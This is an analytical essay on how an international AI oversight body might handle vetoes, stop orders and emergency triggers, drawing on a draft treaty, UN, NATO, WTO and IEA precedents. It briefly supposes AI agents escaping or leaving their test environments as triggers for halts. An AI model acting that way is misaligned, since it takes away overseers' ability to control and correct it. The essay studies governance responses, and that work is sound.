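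The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used a stronger version of this idea since 1995. Before then, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because members had to adopt it by consensus. Under the WTO's rules, members adopt a ruling unless there is a consensus to reject it, and that consensus would have to include the country that won. Members have never rejected a ruling this way. But the WTO kept ordinary consensus for appointing appeal judges, and the United States used it to block every appointment from 2017. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. Since then, a losing country has been able to keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court that can't sit. An AI charter with a good rule for stop orders could fail in the same way if one member can block the appointment of its reviewers.

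## A veto for the United States and China

The United States could block the appointment of judges at the World Trade Organization because every member had that power. A charter can also give only certain countries a veto, which lets any one of them block a decision that has enough votes to pass. The United States and China are the obvious candidates because they are home to most frontier developers. Either government might refuse to join without a veto, but a veto would let it cancel any order to its own developers, leaving the body unable to restrain either country.

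### Would they join without one?

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, shows what can happen when a great power loses a vote. When the League's Assembly judged a dispute, it did not count the votes of the countries involved. In February 1933 it voted 42 to 1, with only Japan against, to adopt a report that refused to recognise the state Japan had set up in Manchuria. Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the League a month later and kept Manchuria.

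The founders of the United Nations wanted to avoid a repeat. When smaller countries objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945, Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, tore up a copy of the draft charter in front of them to show that defeating the veto would destroy the charter.

A more hopeful argument is that the two powers would seldom use a veto if both were frightened enough. *The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists rivals that allied against a common enemy. For example, Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and China's Communists and Nationalists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The essay concedes that AI may not look like a clear or external enemy, and that such coalitions last only as long as the threat. Its examples are also all alliances that did form, so they are little help in estimating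 how often rivals facing a common danger fail to ally.

The argument against a veto is that it would protect the developers the body most needs to restrain. The United States and China could block any order that hurt them, leaving countries with no frontier developer exposed to the risks of American and Chinese models.

One formula captures both arguments. Suppose a government thinks the body would halt domestic developers with probability *a*, for a loss of *C*, and its rival's developers with probability *b*, for a gain in safety of *G*. Without vetoes, joining is worth *bG* − *aC*. If both countries have a veto and always use it to protect their own developers, both terms fall to zero. The veto therefore removes the main reason to stay out, along with much of the reason to join.

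### A draft treaty with two countries in charge

The same institute has made the fullest attempt to write such a veto into a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to halt AI development before anyone builds a system that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

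The treaty would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Developers could train freely below 10²² operations, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform in about a week. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need permission and monitoring, and above 10²⁴ the treaty would ban training. Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence at 10²⁴, rather than a ban. The treaty's limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, which used about three times as much computation. People could keep using existing models, but a developer could add no more than 10²³ operations of further training to them.

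The draft has two main organs. The Executive Council initially has only the United States and China as members, and it decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body is the expert staff, led by a director-general whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall.

| Decision | Who takes it | What the United States or China can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, budget and choice of director-general (Article III) | Executive Council | Block it |
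| Emergency change to a limit (Article III) | Director-general, for 30 days | End it by withholding approval after 30 days |
| Start of a monitored training run (Article IV) | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Refuse permission |
| Order to pause a training run (Article IV) | Technical body | Veto it |
| Inspection of a suspicious site (Article X) | Executive Council | Block it, even on its own territory |
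| Finding that a country broke the treaty (Article XI) | Executive Council | Block it |
| Sabotage of or attack on a forbidden project (Article XII) | Any member of the treaty | Act without a vote |
| Amendment (Article XIV) | Executive Council | Block it |
| Withdrawal (Article XV) | The departing government | Leave after 12 months' notice |

#### Emergency changes

The director-general can immediately change the computation limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless both Council members approve it, so either member can end it by withholding approval.

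The draft is less clear about whether a member could end the change sooner. It gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body, and Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the body's rapid decisions must be subject to that veto. If the veto applies from the first hour, the 30 days offer no protection. A charter should state when a veto can first take effect.

A rule that changes need consensus favors lenient governments over strict ones when the technology keeps improving. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a limit that started at 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²⁴/3ᵗ after *t* years to hold ability constant, or about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. After a little more than four years it would reach 10²², the level at which monitoring begins. A government that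 wanted more capable models could get them by refusing every reduction.

The draft would ban research into more efficient training to slow this drift, though such a ban would be hard to verify. Members could also reverse the default, so that the limit falls on a schedule unless both countries agree to keep it where it is.

#### Starting and stopping a training run

Article IV makes a monitored run easier to block than to stop. Inspectors from both countries must be at the site and approve the run in writing before it begins, so each government can keep the other's developers from starting. If the technical body later sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. This is a stop order, so either Council member could veto it. The United States could therefore veto a pause in an American developer's run, even though the run needed China's approval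 to begin. Letting inspectors withdraw their approval partway through would be a simple way to close this gap, but the article doesn't mention it.

#### Inspections and enforcement

Either country could also block an inspection of a suspected secret data centre on its own soil. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's voting rule is the reverse of theirs. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. That rule would be much better for an AI body, but it isn't enough by itself. Governments have been so wary of confrontation that none has ever requested such an inspection under the convention.

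The draft makes up for some of this by relying on the two countries' intelligence services. It requires the technical body to give both governments everything it learns. If China blocked an inspection, American analysts would still have satellite images and informants, and the refusal itself would look suspicious.

Real enforcement happens outside the Council. Any member of the treaty with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, though it should normally try sanctions and similar measures first. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could block any criticism. Members also promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets the treaty's conditions, but the United States or China seems unlikely to keep this promise after an attack on its own territory. The draft therefore relies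 mostly on the two powers' fear of each other to restrain them, and little on voting.

#### New members, amendments and withdrawal

Other governments could join the treaty and attend some Council debates, but they would have no vote. The draft leaves open which of them might later join the Council. Adding one would change the governance structure, so it would need an amendment that both founding members support. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small because each new member would also get a veto, which would make agreement harder to reach.

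The drawback is that amendments take effect for everyone as soon as the Council agrees, so two governments could rewrite the obligations of all the others, which may only submit suggestions. A country that objected could leave, but during its 12 months' notice it would have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters under supervision. It could also still be attacked if it restarted forbidden work. These terms might keep a small country in the treaty, but they would probably not persuade a departing superpower to hand over its data centres.

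#### Doubts about the draft

The draft describes its numbers as guesses and acknowledges that the political will for the treaty does not exist. It also accepts that the United States would lose its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the treaty might help authoritarian governments. It can't predict how well the treaty would catch covert projects. But it sees no point in leaving either power out, because a halt by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

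Critics of a pause, such as Amodei, reject the treaty's aim regardless of who sits on its Council. Countries outside the Council have a separate objection, which is that the treaty lets two governments amend everyone's obligations. This falls far short of the multilateral framework Guterres has asked for. A drafter could keep the founding members' veto over stop orders but require a vote of all members for amendments.

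### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the US delegate Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal for an international nuclear authority to the 12-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, violators would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give up its bombs after the controls were working.

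Baruch had added the rule on punishment himself. The plan grew out of a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Their report did not ask the great powers to give up the veto. Acheson thought Baruch's wording would add nothing to the treaty and would probably ruin any chance of Soviet agreement. Critics also argued that punishing a great power means war, and that governments would decide for themselves whether to fight, whatever the voting rule.

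Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and the veto would stay. The Soviet government did not want to open its mines and factories first, and it expected a Western majority to control the new authority.

In early December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that no country could use the Security Council veto to obstruct the inspectors' work once the system was running. But he didn't give up the veto on punishment.

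On 30 December, ten countries on the Commission voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, none voted against it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council. In June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the Commission's work, and it tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether the veto ended the plan. Some agree with Acheson that Baruch made a difficult negotiation hopeless over a rule with little practical value. Others put more weight on distrust. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither country was willing to take the risks the other required for an agreement. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs earlier. Stalin had ordered an all-out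 programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke.

Distrust seems the better explanation. Molotov's concession narrowed the argument over the veto, but the two sides still couldn't agree on who would disarm first or how far inspectors could go. Dropping the rule on punishment would not have settled either dispute. It might have prolonged the talks, though there is no way to know.

In 1946 the United States had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union was racing to build one, whereas today the United States and China both have advanced AI developers and could restrain them at the same time. The Soviet distinction between inspection and punishment may still be useful, because a government that refuses to let others punish it may accept inspectors it cannot veto.

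### When a permanent member is the accused

The Security Council is a long-running example of a veto. A substantive decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. (Before 1966 the Council had 11 members and needed seven votes.) The table lists some cases in which the Council voted on a resolution against the use of force by a permanent member or its ally.

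| Year | Subject | For and against | Who cast the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Attack on Egypt | 7–2 | Britain and France |
| 1956 | Soviet intervention in Hungary | 9–1 | Soviet Union |
| 1980 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | 13–2 | Soviet Union |
| 1983 | American invasion of Grenada | 11–1 | United States |
| 2022 | Russian invasion of Ukraine | 11–1 | Russia |

The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but the rule doesn't cover sanctions or the use of force, and the Council has seldom applied it.

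Members can sometimes get around a veto. In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed action over Egypt, the Security Council used a procedural vote, which no one can veto, to send the matter to the General Assembly. The Assembly called for a ceasefire, and British and French troops left before the end of the year, though American pressure on the pound probably did more than the Assembly's vote to make them leave. In 2022 the Council took the same route over Ukraine, and the Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but Russia continued the war. An AI body's plenary could likewise condemn an American or Chinese veto, but no ally has the leverage over either country that the United States had over Britain in 1956.

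The veto has helped keep the great powers in the United Nations, as its supporters promised. No permanent member has left, and the Security Council has imposed sanctions on many other countries, including Iran and North Korea. An AI body with a veto could similarly act against a reckless developer in a third country. This would be useful, particularly as capable models become cheaper to train, but the body would not restrain the frontier developers in the United States and China.

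Countries that hold a veto are unlikely to agree to narrow it later. In 2015 France and Mexico asked the permanent members of the UN Security Council to refrain voluntarily from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. More than 100 countries have supported the idea, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members, so any one of them can block a limit on the veto. An AI body's charter would have to include limits on the veto from the beginning.

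### What Washington and Beijing accept today

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He kept restrictions on chip exports out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

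Five days later, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next meeting was due by November. The countries would also set up a channel for communicating about incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

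In a fuller account on 10 November, Bessent said he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two governments. A week later, public statements still hadn't specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

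The chip dispute got worse in the meantime. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but its account described no specific safety mechanism. The US government had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option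 to contain chip row*.

The two countries' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend (АиФ, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). A broad agreement on AI there looks unlikely. In July, unnamed sources said Washington had hollowed out the summit's agenda and saw the event as a backdrop for a meeting between the two presidents (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026).

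None of these arrangements needs a veto, because neither country has given the other a vote. Each decides for itself whether to send a warning, and neither has promised to act on one. Trump opposes global rules, so his administration is very unlikely to let other countries outvote it on a stop order. Xi has spoken more favourably of joint control, and China has accepted a two-thirds vote in the World AI Cooperation Organization. But that organisation can't stop a developer, so we don't know whether China would accept being outvoted on a stop order. For now, a drafter should assume that both governments would insist on some kind of veto over a long halt.

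### Narrower vetoes

A veto doesn't have to cover every decision. The table compares four versions, assuming the United States and China hold the same veto.

| What the veto covers | Effect on a country's own developers | Effect on its rival's developers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resuming | It can prevent any stop | It can prolong a halt | The body can restrain neither country |
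| Resuming only | It must accept a stop | It can prolong a halt | A rival can turn a short halt into a ban |
| Continuing a stop after 30 days | It must accept 30 days | Its rival must accept 30 days too | Some dangers take longer to fix |
| Punishment only | It must accept inspections and stop orders | Its rival must accept them too | A government can ignore an order and block the penalty |

A veto that can block a resumption but not a stop makes sense if a wrongful release does more lasting harm than a wrongful halt. A developer can restart a training run, but no one can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied. However, Beijing could keep OpenAI halted for years by vetoing every proposal to let it resume, and Washington could do the same to DeepSeek. Fear of retaliation would discourage this only while both countries had something to lose. If one country's developers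 were halted and the other's weren't, the second country would have a strong reason to delay the resumption.

A time limit would reduce the abuse. The objection could expire after, say, 30 days unless independent reviewers reported that the developer had not met the conditions for resuming. A government could then delay a developer briefly on its own, but it would have to convince the reviewers to get a longer halt.

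The reverse arrangement is easier for a host government to accept. The body could stop a developer at once by majority vote, and the developer's home government could veto only an extension beyond 30 days. If a halt would otherwise last a year and cost the same every month, and both governments end every halt after a month, the cost in the formula for joining falls from *C* to *C*/12. If half of the safety gain comes in the first month, joining is worth *bG*/2 − *aC*/12. When each country's developers are equally likely to face a halt, joining is worthwhile if *G* is more than a sixth of *C*. With no veto, *G* would have to be larger than *C*.

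The result depends heavily on how much a month's delay improves safety. The figure of one half is invented, but it is plausible when agents have escaped and engineers need time to close the route and warn other companies. If the danger lies in what a model will be able to do once its training is complete, a month's delay achieves very little. The charter would also have to forbid the body from reissuing the order on day 31 without new evidence, because the veto would otherwise be worthless to the host governments.

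Technology could enforce a one-directional veto. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would keep running only while several countries renewed their approval. The chips would stop by default, so neither the developer nor its government could ignore an objection. Scher and colleagues left the idea out of their draft's text, preferring milder deterrents. Such chips would also let each country shut down much of the other's economy, and after November's chip restrictions neither is likely to trust the other with that power.

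The most promising compromise is to let the United States and China veto some of the body's decisions but not others. No country should be able to veto a warning, an inspection or a stop of up to 30 days. The United States and China could each veto a longer stop of their own developers, as well as any punishment. Independent reviewers would decide when a developer had met the conditions for resuming early. Either government could still shield a dangerous project after the first month, but by then the other members would have seen the inspectors' evidence. They could restrict their purchases from the developer or warn their hospitals and banks to disconnect its models.

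## How often to meet, and who acts between meetings

A board that can halt a developer for 30 days must be able to meet on the first day of the halt. Most AI diplomacy follows a yearly schedule, so a charter must specify who can act between meetings.

### A yearly calendar

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. It found that the lead in these scores changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. The table applies this rate to different meeting schedules. It also gives the average wait for the next meeting if a model crosses a capability threshold at a random moment, which is half the interval between meetings.

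| Time between meetings | Changes of lead between meetings | Average wait for the next meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7.3 | 6 months |
| 6 months | 3.6 | 3 months |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 0.6 | 2 weeks |
| 1 week | 0.1 | 3 to 4 days |

The number of times the lead changes is a reasonable guide to how quickly members' knowledge goes out of date. A change of lead isn't necessarily a new danger, though, because the new leader may be only slightly ahead. The count can also miss dangers, since a model can become very good at hacking without leading overall, and developers use models internally before anyone else can test them.

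| Body or series | How often it meets | What happens in between |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Once a year: Geneva in July 2026, New York in 2027 | No one can take decisions for it |
| UN scientific panel | It owes the UN one summary report a year | It can publish short briefs on single topics |
| AI summits | Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025, New Delhi in February 2026 | Each host prepares its own summit |
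| Network of national AI institutes | It has no fixed public calendar | Members run joint tests |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its plenary is due to meet once a year | A secretariat will prepare the next meeting |
| G7 and G20 | Leaders meet once a year | Ministers and officials meet, and leaders sometimes hold video calls |
| US-China dialogue | It has no fixed calendar | The two governments plan a channel for incident reports |

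The UN panel released its first brief in September 2026, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The gap between AI summits has grown, from less than seven months between the first two to a full year between the last two. The G7 has also been slow to follow up on its leaders' meeting with the heads of AI companies in Évian on 17 June 2026. The Paris meeting in November, which ABC Color describes as a continuation of those contacts, came nearly five months later. The Hugging Face breach happened within a month after the Évian meeting.

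The most detailed advice on summit frequency is from Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They compared three schedules:

- a yearly summit, with working groups and regular online meetings in between;
- a summit about every six months, with dates that the organisers could move; and
- a yearly summit, with one interim meeting at which a core group of countries would discuss technical progress.

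Velasco and colleagues chose the third option and also wanted a small permanent team to serve successive hosts. Summits every six months had kept leaders' attention, but they had strained hosts that had no permanent staff to help them and left governments little time to carry out one set of promises before negotiating the next.

Their plan suits a series of summits, which they describe as a forum for dialogue without the authority to make decisions. It could also work for revising capability thresholds. But even if the interim meeting fell exactly halfway through the year, the average wait for a meeting would be three months, which would make an incident warning useless and is far too long for most stop orders. Monthly meetings, which the Allies chose for their Supreme War Council in 1917, would still mean an average wait of two weeks.

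### Standing representatives and emergency sessions

Standing representatives are delegates who live where the body has its headquarters and can meet at short notice. Each NATO member keeps an ambassador in Brussels, and the ambassadors meet at least once a week as the North Atlantic Council. On 12 September 2001, probably sooner than foreign ministers could have gathered, they agreed that the alliance's mutual-defence clause would cover the previous day's attacks on New York and Washington if the attacks proved to have come from abroad.

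A body that can meet on any working day needs a permanent office for every member, which a small government may not be able to afford. The International Monetary Fund reduces this cost by letting countries share a director. Its board in Washington has 25 directors for about 190 countries, and most of the directors represent a group of countries. An AI body could do the same, though a shared delegate can't easily vote for a stop order that half the group opposes.

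It is also unclear whom governments would send, a problem that a former chief of staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) raises in IPS Journal. The Basel Committee, which writes rules for banks, works because its members send officials with roughly the same job. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the existing ones can't investigate or punish companies. Many delegates would therefore be diplomats who had to ask several ministries before voting. The charter should make each government name one office that can instruct its delegate within hours, at any time of day.

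A cheaper option is to have no standing representatives and call an emergency session when something happens. Members then lose time travelling or setting up the secure video links they would need to discuss a software flaw that attackers could still use. If only the chair can call a session, a chair whose own country hosts the developer in question may never do so. The charter could give this right to the head of the secretariat and to any member, and require the meeting to begin within, say, 12 hours.

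### The silence procedure

NATO also makes many decisions without a meeting. The secretary general sends the members a draft and a deadline. If no member objects in writing by then, the draft becomes a decision. If a member does object, which is called "breaking silence", the members have to negotiate again.

A silence procedure removes a common cause of delay, which is governments not answering. Suppose all 29 members support a proposal, but each has a 95% chance of replying by the deadline. If the rule requires a written yes from everyone, the proposal has a 23% chance of passing. Under a silence procedure, it is certain to pass because no one objects.

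The procedure doesn't help when a member really opposes a decision. In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the United States wanted NATO to start planning the defence of Turkey. The secretary general put the proposal under silence, and France and Belgium broke silence shortly before the deadline, with Germany's support. Six days later the other members moved the decision to a committee on which France did not sit, and it passed there once Germany and Belgium had agreed. An AI body in which the United States or China could break silence would face the same problem with any order to their developers, and would have no such committee.

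The silence procedure can also make decisions harder to reach. The UN General Assembly normally decides by majority vote. When the pandemic stopped it from meeting in March 2020, it began adopting texts if no country objected by a deadline at least 72 hours away, so any one country could block a text that most others supported.

Small governments bear most of the risk in a silence procedure, because a ministry that hasn't read the proposal counts as agreeing to it. With a six-hour deadline, half the world would be asleep for much of the time. An AI body could use the procedure for routine matters, such as a new format for incident reports, but shouldn't use it for stop orders. It could let any member extend the deadline once, by a day.

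### Leaving it to the secretariat

The body's own staff can act fastest, since they don't need anyone's vote. At the World Health Organization, for example, the director-general decides whether to declare an international health emergency, after taking advice from a committee of experts. The committee was divided over the new coronavirus when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and he waited. It met again a week later, and he declared an emergency the same day. The declaration didn't need a vote by the 196 countries that had accepted the International Health Regulations, but it required little of them, and many reacted only in March.

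Governments worry that a secretariat with this kind of freedom will pursue its own aims. The political scientist Ranjit Lall, who also co-wrote the summit proposal, tested this worry in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017). He compared the performance of more than 50 international organisations, partly using evaluations that donor governments had made to decide where to spend their aid, and studied UN food agencies in detail. Organisations whose staff had more freedom from member states in setting policy tended to perform better. Lall concluded that performance suffers mainly because governments use organisations for narrow national ends, and less because staff pursue their own aims.

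He also found that a charter can't guarantee this freedom, because governments find informal ways to interfere despite the rules. Secretariats kept their independence when they had strong partners outside national governments, such as charities and other international bodies, or when their work was too technical for governments to supervise closely.

The study compares organisations at one point in time, so governments may leave a secretariat alone because it already does its job well, rather than the other way round. Many of the organisations deliver aid, and none of them gives orders to a superpower's leading companies. Still, the findings support giving the staff of an AI body real tasks. Testing frontier models is technical enough to protect the staff from some interference, and they could work with national AI institutes and universities as outside partners. The developers would be riskier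 partners, because the body would gain little from its staff's independence from governments if they came to depend on the industry instead.

### The International Energy Agency's trigger

An automatic trigger goes further than delegation, because members decide in advance what will happen and staff only report that the condition has been met. The most elaborate example is the emergency system of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Oil-importing countries founded the IEA in November 1974, about a year after Arab producers cut off oil to some of them.

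The agency's treaty, in the 2022 version in Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, has three triggers:

| Loss of oil supply, compared with normal consumption | What members must do |
|---|---|
| 7% for the group as a whole | Each cuts its own consumption by 7%, and they share the available oil |
| 12% for the group as a whole | Each cuts its own consumption by 10%, and they share the available oil |
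| More than 7% for one member | That member absorbs the first 7%, and the others make up the rest |

The secretariat doesn't have to wait until the oil is gone. It can act when it reasonably expects a loss of this size. In practice the decision falls to the executive director, who makes the formal "findings" that set off the system, as Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role* explains. The treaty then sets a deadline for each step:

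1. The secretariat reports its finding to all members.
2. Within 48 hours, a committee of senior officials meets to check the data.
3. Within another 48 hours, the committee reports to the Governing Board, on which every member sits.
4. The Board meets within 48 hours of receiving the report.
5. If the Board doesn't stop the measures within a further 48 hours, they stand, and members have 15 days to carry them out.

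The measures are therefore final after eight days at most and in force after 23. If the secretariat fails to act, any member can ask it for a finding. If it doesn't issue one within 72 hours, that member can take the matter to the committee and then to the Board, which can start the measures itself by majority vote. A timid or captured secretariat can delay the measures by only a few days.

#### Who can stop the measures

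The measures take effect without a vote, but members can vote to stop them. The 2022 text gives each of 30 countries three general votes, 90 in all, and divides another 100 among them according to how much oil they consume. The United States has 45 of the 190 votes, Japan 17 and Germany 10.

The Board needs 114 of the 190 votes (60%) and 68 of the 90 general votes to stop a group-wide measure. Each of the 30 countries has three general votes, so at least 23 must agree, and any eight can keep the measure in force. Four can do it if they are large enough, as the United States, Japan, Germany and France are, but the United States can't do it alone. Stopping measures that help only one country takes 81 general votes, or 27 countries, so any four can keep them going.

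The treaty favours action in another way. If the Board votes to stop the measures, it can later reverse that decision by an ordinary majority, which needs the same 114 votes but only half of the general votes cast.

The system ends much as it starts. Once the secretariat finds that the shortage has fallen below the trigger level, the measures lapse unless a special majority votes to keep them. This is a precedent for letting independent reviewers decide when a developer may resume, and allowing members to overrule them only by a large majority.

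#### What members did instead

The IEA has never activated this system. It came closest in 1979, when the revolution in Iran cut oil supplies. The price of oil more than doubled, but the group's supply loss stayed below 7%. Sweden said its own loss was larger and asked for help under the single-country trigger, but the agency did not activate that either. A price rise couldn't trigger the system then and still can't, because prices can rise for reasons other than a shortage (US Department of Energy, 2013).

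Members turned to a looser arrangement, in which they agree case by case to sell oil from their emergency reserves. They have done this six times, in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022 and again in 2026, according to IEA (2026). According to OECD's *IEA emergency response reviews*, the agency's first reviews of its members' preparations, from 1979 to 1981, looked at whether members could cut consumption, and later ones moved towards stock releases.

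Members have been able to act quickly without the trigger. They agreed on a contingency plan six days before the Gulf War began and activated it on 17 January 1991, as the fighting started. The plan made 2.5 million barrels a day available to the market, mostly from stocks, according to IEA (2005). After Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, members took four days to agree to release 2 million barrels a day for an initial 30 days, according to the law blog Jus Cogens (2005).

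The largest release came in 2026, when war in the Middle East disrupted tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. The executive director called an extraordinary meeting on 10 March, and the next day all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, the IEA announced. The agency called the supply disruption the largest in the history of the world oil market, yet its members still acted by unanimous decision instead of using the formal trigger.

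Delivering the oil took much longer than agreeing to release it. On 2 October, the G7 leaders agreed on a video call to a coordinated release of 100 million barrels through the International Energy Agency (IEA). Five days later, IEA members supported speeding up the March release, with priority for diesel. JPMorgan analysts read this as faster delivery of oil that members had already promised, according to UA.News' *IEA accelerates oil reserve release amid tight diesel market* (2026).

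Members probably avoided the trigger because it would have forced them to ration fuel at home and share oil with other countries, while a stock release only required them to sell oil at a high price. Preparing for the trigger was still useful, because it gave members the oil, data and contacts to act within days when a crisis came. The treaty required them to collect data from oil companies and hold reserves, which must now cover 90 days of net imports. OECD's *Partnership of International Organisations for Effective International Rulemaking* also describes two rehearsals. One takes place entirely by email, to test whether officials in their own capitals can answer and supply data, and the other brings delegates to Paris.

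The comparison with AI is limited because a country that releases oil helps itself as well as the others, while a government that halts its own developer gives up income and perhaps its lead in AI. Members agreed unanimously and easily in March 2026 because they all wanted cheaper oil, and an AI body couldn't count on the same agreement for stop orders.

### Could a test score stop a training run?

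A drafter could copy the IEA's system closely. The secretariat would report that a model had crossed a capability threshold, safeguards would start by default, and only a large majority could cancel them. The IEA's 48-hour periods would have to shrink to perhaps six hours, so that the whole procedure took a day.

Measurement is the first difficulty. Oil companies count barrels, and the treaty requires members to make sure the companies report them. Tests for dangerous AI abilities are much less exact, and AI developers have no treaty obligation to report anything to an international body.

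Even a good test would raise many false alarms, because few models are dangerous enough to stop. Suppose that evaluators test 100 models a year and two are over the threshold. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would flag about 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so nearly three quarters of the automatic halts would be mistakes. If a second, independent test with the same error rates had to confirm the first, about 87% of the halts would be right, but the share of dangerous models missed would rise from 10% to 19%.

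The measure should therefore depend on how reliable the signal is. A single test result could automatically start a second test, closer monitoring and a notice to the board, none of which burdens the developer much. A halt could start automatically when there is little to dispute, such as when a developer's own logs show that an agent has left its test environment. The halt would last a day or two and lapse unless the board voted to continue it, much as the director-general's emergency changes lapse in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

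A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it, and a crisis can do serious damage without reaching it, as the 1979 oil shock did. The charter should let the secretariat or any member raise an alarm about a model that hasn't reached a threshold, just as IEA members can ask for a finding.

Members could also decide in advance how to respond to an event they can see coming, as in the plan of January 1991. If a developer announces a training run that may produce a model much better at hacking, the board could agree beforehand what will happen if it does. Governments may find it easier to agree on this before they know whose model will be the first to reach that level.

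### The call to convene states

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the closest thing to a trigger for meetings in current AI diplomacy. Its third point asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the appeal when Finland published it on 21 September 2026, and the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day.

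Under this proposal, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, whereas in the IEA's system it leads to a measure that members can meet to stop. The difference matters most when governments disagree, because the model would keep running if the meeting ended without agreement. The statement doesn't specify the thresholds, as the Hindustan Times points out, or who would decide that a model had crossed one, or how soon the states would have to meet. The proposal would be useful if they convened within a day and a board could vote on the spot, but if the meeting took three months to arrange, the lead would probably have changed hands once or twice by then.

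Stanciuc noted that the first list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. More countries have joined since, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has, so the states that convened had no power to give orders to most frontier developers. Britain may take the idea further, because Libnanews reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions when it chairs the group in 2027.

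The former OECD official writing in IPS Journal would add compulsory risk registers and an emergency mechanism like the planned Chinese-American channel. She also wants an independent technical body, and cites the OECD's convention against bribery, under which experts prepare a report on each country and members approve it by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block it. An AI body could likewise approve technical findings about a developer without the consent of the developer's home government.

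### The network of national AI institutes

Someone must determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the best existing candidates are the government institutes that test AI. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China isn't among them. ABC Color reported that the signatories of the Paris call promised to build on the network's work when they create a common way to evaluate models.

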